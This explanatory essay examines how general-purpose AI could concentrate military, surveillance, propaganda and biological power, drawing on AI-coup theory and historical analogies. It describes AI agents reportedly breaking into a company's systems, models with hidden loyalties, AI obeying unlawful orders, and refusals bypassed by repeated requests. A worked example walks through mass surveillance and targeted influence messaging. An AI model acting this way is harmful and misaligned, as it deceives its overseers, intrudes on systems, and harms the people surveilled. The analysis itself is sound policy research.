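# General-purpose AI and the concentration of military, propaganda, surveillance and biological power

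## How one AI model can serve four kinds of power

General-purpose AI is software that can do many different tasks from written instructions, without being built for each one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A person can ask the same AI model to translate a letter, repair a computer program or explain a paper in virology. Armies, police forces and propagandists can use these skills to rank military targets, write political messages for a foreign public, read intercepted communications or work on dangerous pathogens. Such work has usually required large numbers of trained people. If one model can do part of each of these jobs, the states and companies that control it may gain power over everyone else. Whether they do depends first on what a model is and who can run it.

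### What a model is

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. The finished weights are in effect the model itself, so anyone who has them and enough computer chips can run the model and alter it.

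The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Copying the resulting weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and much of the argument about who will control AI depends on that difference.

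After the first stage, developers train the model further on smaller, selected datasets, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital might fine-tune a model on X-ray images, and an intelligence agency might use its own past reports. Developers also use this later training as a safeguard, by making the model decline certain requests. Safeguards outside the model include filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and monitoring that lets a company spot an abusive customer and close the account.

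Developers choose which requests a model refuses, and they can choose differently for different customers. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A lawsuit for government records revealed the request.

### Who can run one

The developer can always run its own model, including versions it never releases. Customers send requests over the internet, through a chat window or a programming interface, while the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company operates. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The developer can watch what customers do, change the model they use or cut them off.

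Governments are often ordinary customers of AI developers. Around 500 federal, state and local bodies in the United States use Claude, according to figures from its developer, Anthropic, cited in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). The US Department of Defense's internal portal offers models from three competing suppliers, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). For secret work, a government can have a closed model installed on a classified network, cut off from the public internet, where the developer sees far less of what users do. The supplier relationship still matters there, and either side can end it. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products after the company objected to Claude being used for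 mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the weights. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). Open-weight models appeal to governments because the supplier receives no data and cannot withdraw the model.

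That independence comes with the loss of most safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that monitoring, filters and account bans all require control over access, so a developer cannot impose them on every copy once the weights are public. A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users with the weights can often reverse it. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. The developer also cannot recall a release, because copies remain on private machines.

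A stolen closed model would be in the same position. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres may not be able to withstand the most capable attackers.

### Two senses of concentration

People who worry about concentration in AI may mean that one system combines many capabilities, such as translating, writing, sorting and planning, or they may mean that few people control the system. Engineering determines how much a single model can do, while ownership, price, law and secrecy determine how many people control it.

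Diffusion is the spread of a capability to many states, groups or individuals. A versatile system can diffuse as readily as a simple one. A smartphone is a camera, a map, a radio and a telephone, and billions of people own one. An open-weight model can be used for translation, programming and persuasion, and any number of people can copy its files. A reconnaissance satellite, by contrast, does one job, and only some states have ever had one.

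Concentration of power means that a large action requires the consent or labour of fewer people. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the atomic bomb. Leaders of such projects have to persuade many workers that the work is at least acceptable. If capable AI did the work, they would have fewer people to persuade.

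This would strengthen small groups of every sort, including dissidents and small states. It would strengthen a few at the expense of the rest only if access to the best systems stays unequal. 80,000 Hours thinks this is likely enough to worry about, because companies already use some models that they do not release. But it also says access could become more equal if developers come to rely less on expensive training and more on computing power at the time of use. More companies could then catch up with the leaders, giving more people access to equally powerful AI.

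### A worked example: a batch of intercepted messages

Suppose a security service has intercepted 20,000 text messages in one city. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so a simple program splits the messages into batches, passes each batch to the model and collects the answers. An officer then gives four instructions.

The officer first asks for a summary of what people in the city are discussing, and the model writes one, translating where necessary. The officer then asks for a list of everyone named, with any information the messages contain about them. The model merges nicknames and variant spellings as well as it can, which gives the service the beginnings of a file on each person. Doing this with everyone's messages, and not only those of named suspects, is mass surveillance.

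The third instruction is to draft a message to each person on the list that plays on that person's worries and urges them to stay away from Saturday's demonstration. Sending such messages in bulk from accounts that hide their owner is an influence campaign, an organised and usually concealed effort to change what a public believes or does. Finally, the officer asks the model to rank the places mentioned so that patrols know where to go first. The model is then part of a decision-support system, which is software that gathers data and recommends actions to a human who decides. An air force officer could use almost the same wording to ask for a ranking of places to strike.

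Nobody retrained the model between these steps. It would also explain a virology paper attached to one of the messages. But it could not supply everything else each task requires.

| Task | What the model supplies | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the messages | Reading, translation, condensing | Interception equipment or a telephone company's help; legal authority to intercept |
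| List the people named | Finding and matching names | Registers that tie a name to an address, a telephone or a face |
| Draft messages to them | Text in any chosen tone | Contact details, accounts, a channel that delivers the messages |
| Rank places to visit | An order, with reasons | Location data, officers, vehicles, weapons, the power to enter and arrest |
| Explain a virology paper | Background and explanation | A laboratory, materials, people with practical skill |

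States already have most of what is in the right-hand column, and large companies have some of it. A human rights group could download a model as good as the security service's, but it would have no intercepted messages to analyze. Equal access to models therefore does not produce equal power, and it may even widen the gap if the side with the data had too few people to read it.

The same division of labour appears in accounts of military use. Pentagon analysts accessed satellite images and drone footage through a platform called Maven, then passed the material to language models that helped identify targets and write summaries, according to BBC reporting relayed in Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic* (2026).

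The model can also get things wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that current systems still state falsehoods as fact and tend to perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. A batch full of local slang would be hard for the model to process. An error in one step can also affect later ones. If the model treats two people with similar names as one in the second step, it may rank the wrong person's home higher in the fourth.

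Older AI systems such as face recognition are narrow, meaning that each does one task or a few very similar ones. A face-recognition system compares a photograph with a database of faces and returns the likely matches. It may do this extremely well, but it cannot read a message, write one or work out which street to patrol. A ministry that wanted all four services from narrow systems would have to buy or build four of them, each with its own training data and specialists. With a general-purpose model, adding a task can be as simple as writing a new instruction. Narrow systems still have a use, because a general-purpose model can send a photograph to a face-recognition program and include the result in its report.

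### How long a lead can last

Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that the best models are permanently out of reach of everyone but their owners. If they were, the two senses of concentration would be the same. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Epoch's measure combines many standard tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available, found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it, and counted the days between the two dates. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5).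 Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

Four months is probably an underestimate. The statistical test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in as few as 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required a clearly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies withhold some of their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, outside services that host open-weight models may degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the difference.

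The lag also varies with the task. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks for models of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for hacking, dated October 2026, of 6 to 7 months. The lag was about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. A range of 4 to 8 months fits these results better than any single number, but none of the tests measured target ranking, propaganda or virology.

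The lag is so short partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation can spread abilities even when the stronger model's owner keeps the weights secret.

Suppose a government gained exclusive use of a new model in January. Sometime between May and September, rivals could probably download a model that was comparable on general tests. By then, the government would have a newer model. This lag limits how long any particular ability stays exclusive, but the government can renew its lead with each release.

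How much power comes from staying ahead of freely available models depends on the task. For summarising messages, the newest model adds little once a good enough one is free to download. In cyber attack and defence, a few months' advantage may matter a great deal because the two sides compete directly. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before equally capable models circulate without safeguards. Hardware also limits how widely models spread, since the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a household has. Even so, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of the leading models within a year or less.

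### What different kinds of evidence can show

Short leads, unequal data and versatile models have opposing effects on the concentration of power, and no single method can determine their net effect. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI's emerging risks as uneven, with solid observations for some risks and only modelling, laboratory studies or theory for others. The evidence on how AI affects power is uneven in the same way.

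Theoretical arguments can identify the conditions under which AI would concentrate power, but not whether those conditions hold. Histories of earlier weapons and technologies show who gained from them and how quickly rivals caught up, but AI may not resemble them. A natural experiment relies on an accident of geography or history instead of random assignment, such as hills that blocked a radio signal from some villages, and can show how a technology affected a whole society. Controlled experiments randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so they can measure uplift, which is how much better people do a given task with AI than with the tools they had before. Records of systems in use show what armies, propagandists and police have done with AI, as far as anyone has disclosed it. Contracts and court rulings show who is entitled to set a model's limits or switch it off. Surveys and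 forecasts record the expectations of informed people, who have often been wrong about AI.

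## Theoretical arguments that AI could concentrate power

Most theoretical work on AI and power starts from the fact that rulers cannot govern alone. They need soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and informers to report on opponents. East Germany's secret police, for example, needed a large staff and even more informers to watch a small country. These people have some power over the ruler because they can stop cooperating.

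### The argument from human refusal

The argument has four steps:

1. A ruler needs many people to carry out a large action, such as suppressing an uprising.
2. Some of those people may refuse the order, leak it, carry it out slowly or desert.
3. Rulers know this, so they avoid orders that too many of their own people would reject, or they buy obedience with money and concessions.
4. AI that could do the same work, and that obeyed whoever controlled it, would remove the need for these people and the restraint that comes with it.

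*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the first two steps even to dictators, who rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down revolts. Those supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader they dislike, but a dictator with an obedient force of drones and robots would no longer have to keep them satisfied. In established democracies, soldiers rarely attempt coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too. MacAskill and Moorhouse commented on drafts of *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two papers are not independent.

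The fourth step is the speculative one, because Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and cyber attack, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought says these capabilities are far beyond the AI of 2025. The step is easier to accept for reading intercepted messages, where a model can already do part of an official's work, than for guarding a prison or clearing a street, which still takes people.

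A ruler would not have to replace everyone, however. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. People would still have to fuel, repair and load armed drones, but if ten technicians could do what once took a hundred soldiers, the ruler would need to persuade only those ten.

### An illustration with invented numbers

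If a leader gives an unlawful order to N people, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.98 to the power N. If N copies of one AI model do the work instead, the model may have the same 2% chance of refusing, but the copies have the same weights. In the simplest case they all obey or all refuse, so the chance that none refuses is 98% however many there are.

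| Size of group (N) | Chance that nobody refuses, if people decide independently | Chance that nobody refuses, if all are copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 35 | 49% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 98% |
| 200 | 2% | 98% |

An average of two in every hundred refuse in both cases. But a large group of people will usually include someone who refuses, whereas the copies all refuse together one time in fifty. The table also shows that partial automation matters, because replacing 90 out of 100 people with machines that never refuse raises the chance that everyone obeys from 13% to 82%.

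The calculation overstates how much protection people provide. A commander can often replace one soldier who will not fire, so a single refusal may change nothing, although one clerk who leaks the order can expose the whole plan. People also influence one another. Suppose that nobody would refuse half of all unlawful orders, and that each person has a 4% chance of refusing the other half. Each person's average chance of refusing is still 2%, but the chance that all 100 people obey is now 51% instead of 13%. Coup leaders try to create moments when nobody will refuse, and Forethought notes that coups often succeed by making it seem that they have already won.

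The same arithmetic can also make it harder for a leader to get an unlawful order carried out. If developers train a model to refuse such orders 98% of the time, and all its copies respond the same way, an order has a 2% chance of being obeyed whether the leader has ten copies or a million. Some crimes require only one willing person, and among a hundred people who each independently refuse 98% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one will obey.

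This protection is weaker if the leader can try again. A person who refuses an order remembers it and may warn others, but a model often has no record of what it refused in an earlier session. If each new wording had an independent 2% chance of success, a leader who tried a hundred wordings would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI's testers overcame one open-weight model's refusals just by repeating their requests. Forethought recommends that developers keep and review logs, because some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions.

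The leader may also control the training, or be a customer powerful enough to ask for a more compliant model, as the Pentagon did.

Even an honest developer would have to decide what counts as unlawful. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim to be acting lawfully. Forethought considers three ways to train a model for such cases and finds a danger in each. If the model follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writers gain too much power. If it predicts how a committee would rule, the committee could use it to stage a coup. If it interprets the text for itself, someone may find an unforeseen loophole.

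Davidson and his co-authors would therefore raise N again by keeping people in the chain of command. Junior officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would need their cooperation to use a large force. Alternatively, any order to a large group could require approval from several people.

### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

Forethought describes three mechanisms that could help a small group seize power: AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to very capable AI.

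A leader could have respectable reasons to demand AI that obeys him. Heads of state often formally command their armed forces, so it may seem natural for weapons to follow their orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The authors expect close scrutiny of military systems and strong pressure to make them follow the law, but they worry that a war or another emergency would cut that scrutiny short.

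An AI with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the institution that used it while secretly working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Forethought thinks this would be very difficult to arrange today. Researchers have trained models to deceive their users, but the deception is basic and easy to detect, and the training takes a lot of technical work.

The people who develop AI models are a check on power, as soldiers and officials are, because any of them could notice or report a plot. If AI took over the development of new models, an executive might no longer need these people, and one compromised system could help to build others. Better detection might prevent this, but outside inspectors would struggle if the company had much stronger AI than they did or withheld its training data. Forethought recommends that armies buy from several independent developers,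 so that no single company could compromise all their systems.

Exclusive access to a model much better than anyone else's could be dangerous even if the army and the civil service had adopted no AI. A few executives or officials could use the model to plan a campaign, break into military networks or design weapons. Forethought gives three reasons to expect fewer leading developers. First, training costs are rising, and Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Second, AI may speed up AI research, which would help the leader pull ahead. Third, governments may merge the leading projects for national security. Access could also narrow within each project if AI replaced the researchers who now use the best models.

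One objection is that rivals have AI too. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the leading models, which suggests that exclusive access does not last long at present. Forethought replies that a few months could become an enormous gap once AI accelerates its own development. Published measurements of the lag do not show this happening, but they leave out the models that companies keep to themselves, which matter most to this argument.

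AI could also weaken democracy without a coup. Forethought observes that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could investigate every tax return or permit held by its opponents while leaving its allies alone. It could also replace officials whose job is to limit its power, such as electoral commission staff. This part of the theory is closest to existing technology, because much of the work is reading documents and writing decisions.

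### When elites no longer need workers

Ordinary people have power because they can refuse orders, and also because the rich and powerful depend on what they produce. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that sufficiently capable AI and humanoid robots would end this dependence. A country's output and military strength would no longer depend on the size of its population. Its elites would have less reason to pay for public education, and no incentive to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs.

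Forethought compares this with states that depend on revenue from oil or other natural resources. Governments that do not need to tax their citizens often become less accountable to them. A state that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies could also become less accountable to its citizens.

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, also worries about the AI companies. He describes a future in which they absorb much of the world economy and become closely tied to the security services of the United States and China. They could then punish a country by cutting off its access to essential software. This part of his argument requires the leading firms to keep their competitors behind, so cheap open-weight models would weaken it. His argument about labour doesn't depend on this, because workers would lose the power to strike even if anyone could buy machines that did their jobs.

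Carvalho presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very serious consequences. He also lists several things that could slow AI down, including shortages of energy and training data. The supply of computer chips is especially fragile because, according to Carvalho, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 92% of the world's advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the equipment that prints them.

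Thousands of specialists in several countries could therefore still withhold the new chips that every AI-run state would need. This weakens the idea of a ruler who depends on nobody. But withholding chips would limit a government's ability to expand its AI more than its ability to keep using the chips it already had. The scarcity of chips also gives power to the governments that control the supply.

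Institutions might adapt, as they did after the industrial revolution, when Carvalho credits universal suffrage and the welfare state with helping to prevent a catastrophe. But he says that advanced economies built welfare states to head off the threat of socialist revolution. Workers could not make that threat if nobody needed their labor and they faced an army that did not depend on their sons.

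MacAskill and Moorhouse think institutions may also run out of time. They expect advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

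The strength of this comparison depends on the forecast, which MacAskill and Moorhouse reach by assuming that AI can substitute for human researchers and that its total output keeps growing far faster than theirs. If AI spread more slowly, courts and legislatures would have more time to respond. Carvalho suggests that, in the meantime, competition authorities could act against companies that accumulate too much control over the economy, even if consumers were not paying higher prices. Carvalho also suggests that states could choose some legislators by lot and that advanced countries outside the United States could build their own AI systems.

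### AI-enabled autocracy

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) applies the argument from refusal to authoritarian states. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that autocracies can only be as repressive as the people who carry out their orders allow. He names four tools that could remove this limit: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice.

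In Amodei's surveillance example, a shortage of labour protects people where the law does not. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, but until recently it could not have sorted through so much speech. AI could transcribe the recordings and estimate the political loyalties of most citizens. For propaganda, he imagines a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes their opinions. He is writing about AI much more powerful than any that existed at the time.

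Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an extensive surveillance system. He worries next about democracies that are strong in AI, where a small team with AI tools might get round the laws and customs meant to stop governments from turning armies and intelligence agencies against their own citizens. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". He also lists AI companies, including his own, as a threat.

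Amodei has two replies to the objection that rivals have AI too. The first is that defences against drones, hacking and propaganda will work only if the defender's AI is about as good as the attacker's, and a country that uses its AI to build still better AI might pull too far ahead for others to catch up. The second is that, even without such a lead, several powers with equally good AI could deter one another from invading while each repressed its own population.

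Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. His commercial interest matters more in judging his remedies than his account of autocracy. He would deny advanced chips to China and supply AI to democratic armies and intelligence agencies, and both policies could benefit Anthropic. His claim that autocrats depend on human obedience does not rest on his authority, because others made it first.

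AI could concentrate power without creating a permanent tyranny. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between delegating decisions to AI and losing control for good. People who delegate decisions may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the institutions around it. The paper calls disempowerment permanent only when no realistic way back remains, and it requires separate evidence for each step towards that point. For example, a president who replaces half the civil service with obedient AI has concentrated power, but may still lose the next election. To show that he could stay in office permanently, one would also have to explain why elections, courts and rivals within his party could no longer constrain him.

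Forethought suggests that a regime might last because its leaders could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future and could eventually replace even their closest allies. This claim is much stronger than the argument from refusal, which requires only that leaders need fewer people than before.

### Why biological weapons favour small groups

To seize power, a group must be strong enough to overcome everyone else, but it can cause destruction with much less strength if attack is easier than defence. Amodei thinks biological weapons are the most serious case, because a contagious disease spreads by itself while governments have to organise vaccination and treatment for millions of people. He therefore worries that large states and companies could seize power, and that individuals and small groups could carry out mass killings.

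Lack of skill has so far been a major obstacle to making biological weapons. Amodei argues that the people able to make such a weapon are usually highly trained and have a lot to lose, while the people most inclined to mass murder usually lack the training and discipline. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people by releasing the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also tried to produce biological weapons but failed, even though a senior member trained in virology led the work. If AI supplied the missing expertise, many more people might have both the motive and the ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect rapid technological progress to reduce the expertise and resources that biological weapons require.

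A large organisation is likely to include someone who refuses to do something terrible. For the same reason, a large population is likely to include someone who wants to, so the danger grows with the number of people who are able to cause an epidemic. If a million people each had the means, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using them in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 63%.

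Amodei takes seriously the possibility that few people would attempt a biological attack, because it would take months of patient work, might infect the attacker, and would be hard to aim at particular victims. He thinks an attack probably would not happen as soon as millions of people became able to carry one out, but he sees a serious risk over several years.

The spread of biological capabilities to small groups would only partly offset the concentration of power. A group with a biological weapon could kill people or threaten a government, making the state less secure, but the weapon would not make the group any better able to collect taxes, police a city or run a country.

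Amodei warns that an overreaction to bioterrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. A government that cannot tell which of its citizens are dangerous has a reason to watch all of them, and AI would make this cheaper. Suppose a country of 50 million people contained 50 would-be attackers, and a screening system wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Even if the system caught all 50, it would also flag about 500,000 innocent people. The government would then have files on all of them and a popular reason to keep the system.

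Forethought expects that governments may centralise AI development, partly to keep powerful models away from terrorists. This would create the exclusive access that Forethought fears. As a compromise, it proposes letting several trusted bodies, such as auditors and legislators from different parties, use or monitor the dangerous capabilities so that no single group controls them.

Other defences would not require surveillance of the public. Amodei recommends checks on orders for synthetic genes, cleaner indoor air, faster vaccine development and filters that stop models from helping with biological weapons. But developers cannot impose filters on open-weight models, so a government that feared biological attack would have a reason to oppose releasing them, even though these models are one of the main limits on exclusive access.

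## Histories of earlier weapons and general-purpose technologies

No army has yet operated without soldiers, so the theory of AI and power cannot be tested directly, but history can show how earlier technologies changed the number of people a ruler needed. Four questions make the cases comparable: how many people the technology required, whether it had a bottleneck (a scarce input that someone could control), how long the first holder stayed ahead, and what eventually limited that holder's power.

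### Gunpowder and the growth of European states

Europe had more than 1,000 independent political units around the year 1000 and about 30 in the twentieth century. Stuurman gives these figures in *Millennium of European State Formation* while discussing the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought war drove the whole process. As fighting became more expensive, military strength depended more on wealth. The states that survived combined capital with armed force, while rich but thinly populated states fell behind.

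Guns are a common explanation for the rising cost. Kinkel's review of *Empires of the Weak* (2019) summarises the theory, which historians call the military revolution. In this theory, guns and new kinds of fortress forced rulers between 1450 and 1750 to field larger and better-trained armies, which took bigger bureaucracies to manage.

The historian Michael Roberts proposed the idea of a "military revolution" in 1955. Parker (1976) explains in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660* that Roberts began with tactics. Infantry who fired volleys together in thin lines needed long and costly drill. Once a government had paid for that training, it made little sense to send the men home after each campaign, so rulers kept permanent armies. With these, they could fight in several places at once, which took still more men and put a heavier burden on civilians.

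Parker doubts Roberts's dates and his choice of leading reformers. Italian states already had professional standing armies in the fifteenth century. Spain trained its recruits in garrisons for a year or two before sending them to fight, and its infantry routed the Swedish army, one of Roberts's models of reform, at Nördlingen in 1634. Guns also spread slowly within armies. At a muster of Spanish infantry in the Netherlands in 1571, fewer than a third of the 7,509 men carried firearms. Parker finds standing armies and better organisation wherever war was more or less permanent, so constant fighting may have mattered as much as guns.

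Tilly's broader thesis is also disputed. The political scientist Scott Abramson studied European states from 1100 to 1790 and gave more weight to trade and economic conditions than to war. According to *War Did Make States*, which supports Tilly's thesis, Abramson looked at the size and survival of states without directly testing how warfare affected them. Karaman and Pamuk (2013), in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, report that central tax revenue rose in some European states but stagnated or fell in others, so military competition did not strengthen every government that faced it.

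The military revolution theory is weakest outside Europe. J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the features that defined the revolution in Europe. The Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese were building large empires in the same centuries, as StrategyPage notes in a review of the book, and disease did more than military superiority to defeat the peoples of the Americas.

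If Roberts and Tilly are even partly right, gunpowder left fewer rulers in Europe, but each of them needed more soldiers, taxpayers and officials than before. Some of those people could bargain with their rulers. England's Parliament, which controlled taxation, made it illegal in 1689 to keep a standing army in peacetime without its consent. The theorists of AI and power fear that AI could reduce both the number of rulers and the number of people they need.

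### The East India Company's army

The East India Company, a private company, built an army large enough to conquer a subcontinent. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In the eighteenth century it recruited Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, to fight its French rivals and Indian rulers. It won control of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, largely because it had made a deal with one of the enemy's commanders. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the early nineteenth century the Company had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

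The East India Company's weapons gave it no lasting lead. Indian states also had muskets and cannon, and several hired European officers to train their infantry. Mysore destroyed a Company force at Pollilur in 1780. Rivals found it harder to match the Company's revenue from Bengal, or the credit that Indian bankers extended to whoever collected that revenue.

Parliament could restrain the East India Company because the Company depended on a British charter and, in the 1770s, on a government loan. Acts of 1773 and 1784 increased official supervision of the Company. In 1857, much of its Bengal army rebelled. British forces crushed the rebellion, but it led the Crown to take over the Company's territory and troops the following year.

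A modern government could use the law to restrain an AI company in much the same way, provided it did not depend on the company more than the company depended on it. Unlike the sepoys, who mutinied, software would refuse orders only if someone had trained it to. The end of Company rule also did little for the people of India, who were still ruled from Britain.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project. Most of the money went to producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. The Soviet Union got valuable information about the design from spies, but it still had to make the material for every weapon it built.

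The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. It brought the United States less power than one might expect, as it did not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on much of eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin.

Building the atomic bomb took a huge workforce, but using the finished weapons takes very few people. A US president can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress, although officers still have to carry out the order. Nuclear weapons therefore concentrated destructive power among very few people, but like biological weapons, they are of little use for governing.

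Soviet nuclear weapons were the first check on American ones. Treaties later slowed the spread of the bomb to other states. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Fissile material is a large part of the reason so few do. In *Dual Use Deception*, a study of how technology affects arms control, Vaynman and Volpe explain that the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Foreign intelligence services could often find such plants but could not tell what went on inside them.

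The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on inspections to check that states without nuclear weapons were not building them. West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspections for industrial espionage. They also thought inspectors could confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. But the treaty let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Controlling a bottleneck, such as nuclear material, can limit how many states gain a dangerous capability while protecting the position of those that gained it first.

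Advanced chips are a bottleneck for AI, as uranium and plutonium are for nuclear weapons, but only while someone is training or running a model. A state with a stolen bomb design would still need uranium or plutonium for every bomb, but it could run copies of a model from stolen weights on chips it already owned.

### Biological weapons and hands-on skill

Biopreparat was a nominally civilian organisation at the centre of a secret Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed tens of thousands of people, and it expanded after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

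Pasechnik's defection fits the theory that large projects are vulnerable because any member can expose them, but the theory does not easily explain how Biopreparat kept most of its work secret for about fifteen years before he defected. If people decided independently whether to take part, at least one refusal would be likely even in a group far smaller than Biopreparat's workforce. Fear, secrecy and a belief that the other side was doing the same can keep thousands of people at work.

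Aum Shinrikyo's biological work failed even though the cult had money and thousands of members. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, thinks such failures are typical and argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that success depends on how a programme organises its work, how managers run it and whether its social environment helps people share knowledge.

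Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice alongside experienced colleagues and rarely write it down. It matters especially in biology because living organisms are sensitive and unpredictable. Secrecy makes it harder to acquire, because members of a covert group cannot easily ask outsiders for help and their leaders may stop them from talking freely even to one another. Ouagrham-Gormley finds these constraints in South Africa's state programme and in Aum Shinrikyo, as well as in larger programmes.

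Her argument counts against the fear that written instructions alone, from an AI model or anywhere else, would be enough. A summary of her views from George Mason University (2024) extends the argument to AI, on the grounds that new tools create new problems, which take new expertise to solve. That judgement concerned the tools of the time, and researchers have since begun to test it in trials of AI help in laboratories.

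The historical record would also omit any programme that stayed secret. A shortage of skill does not protect against people who already have the skill. The FBI concluded, for example, that one scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

### Electricity

Economists call technologies such as steam power and the computer general-purpose because they keep improving, have uses throughout the economy, and deliver most of their benefits only after other technologies have changed to fit them. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how electricity, another general-purpose technology, affected armed forces from the late nineteenth century onwards.

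People once expected electricity to produce a superweapon. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, radio, electrically fired guns and dozens of other improvements, many of them modest. Even Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. But in the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German ships and helped to defeat the U-boats.

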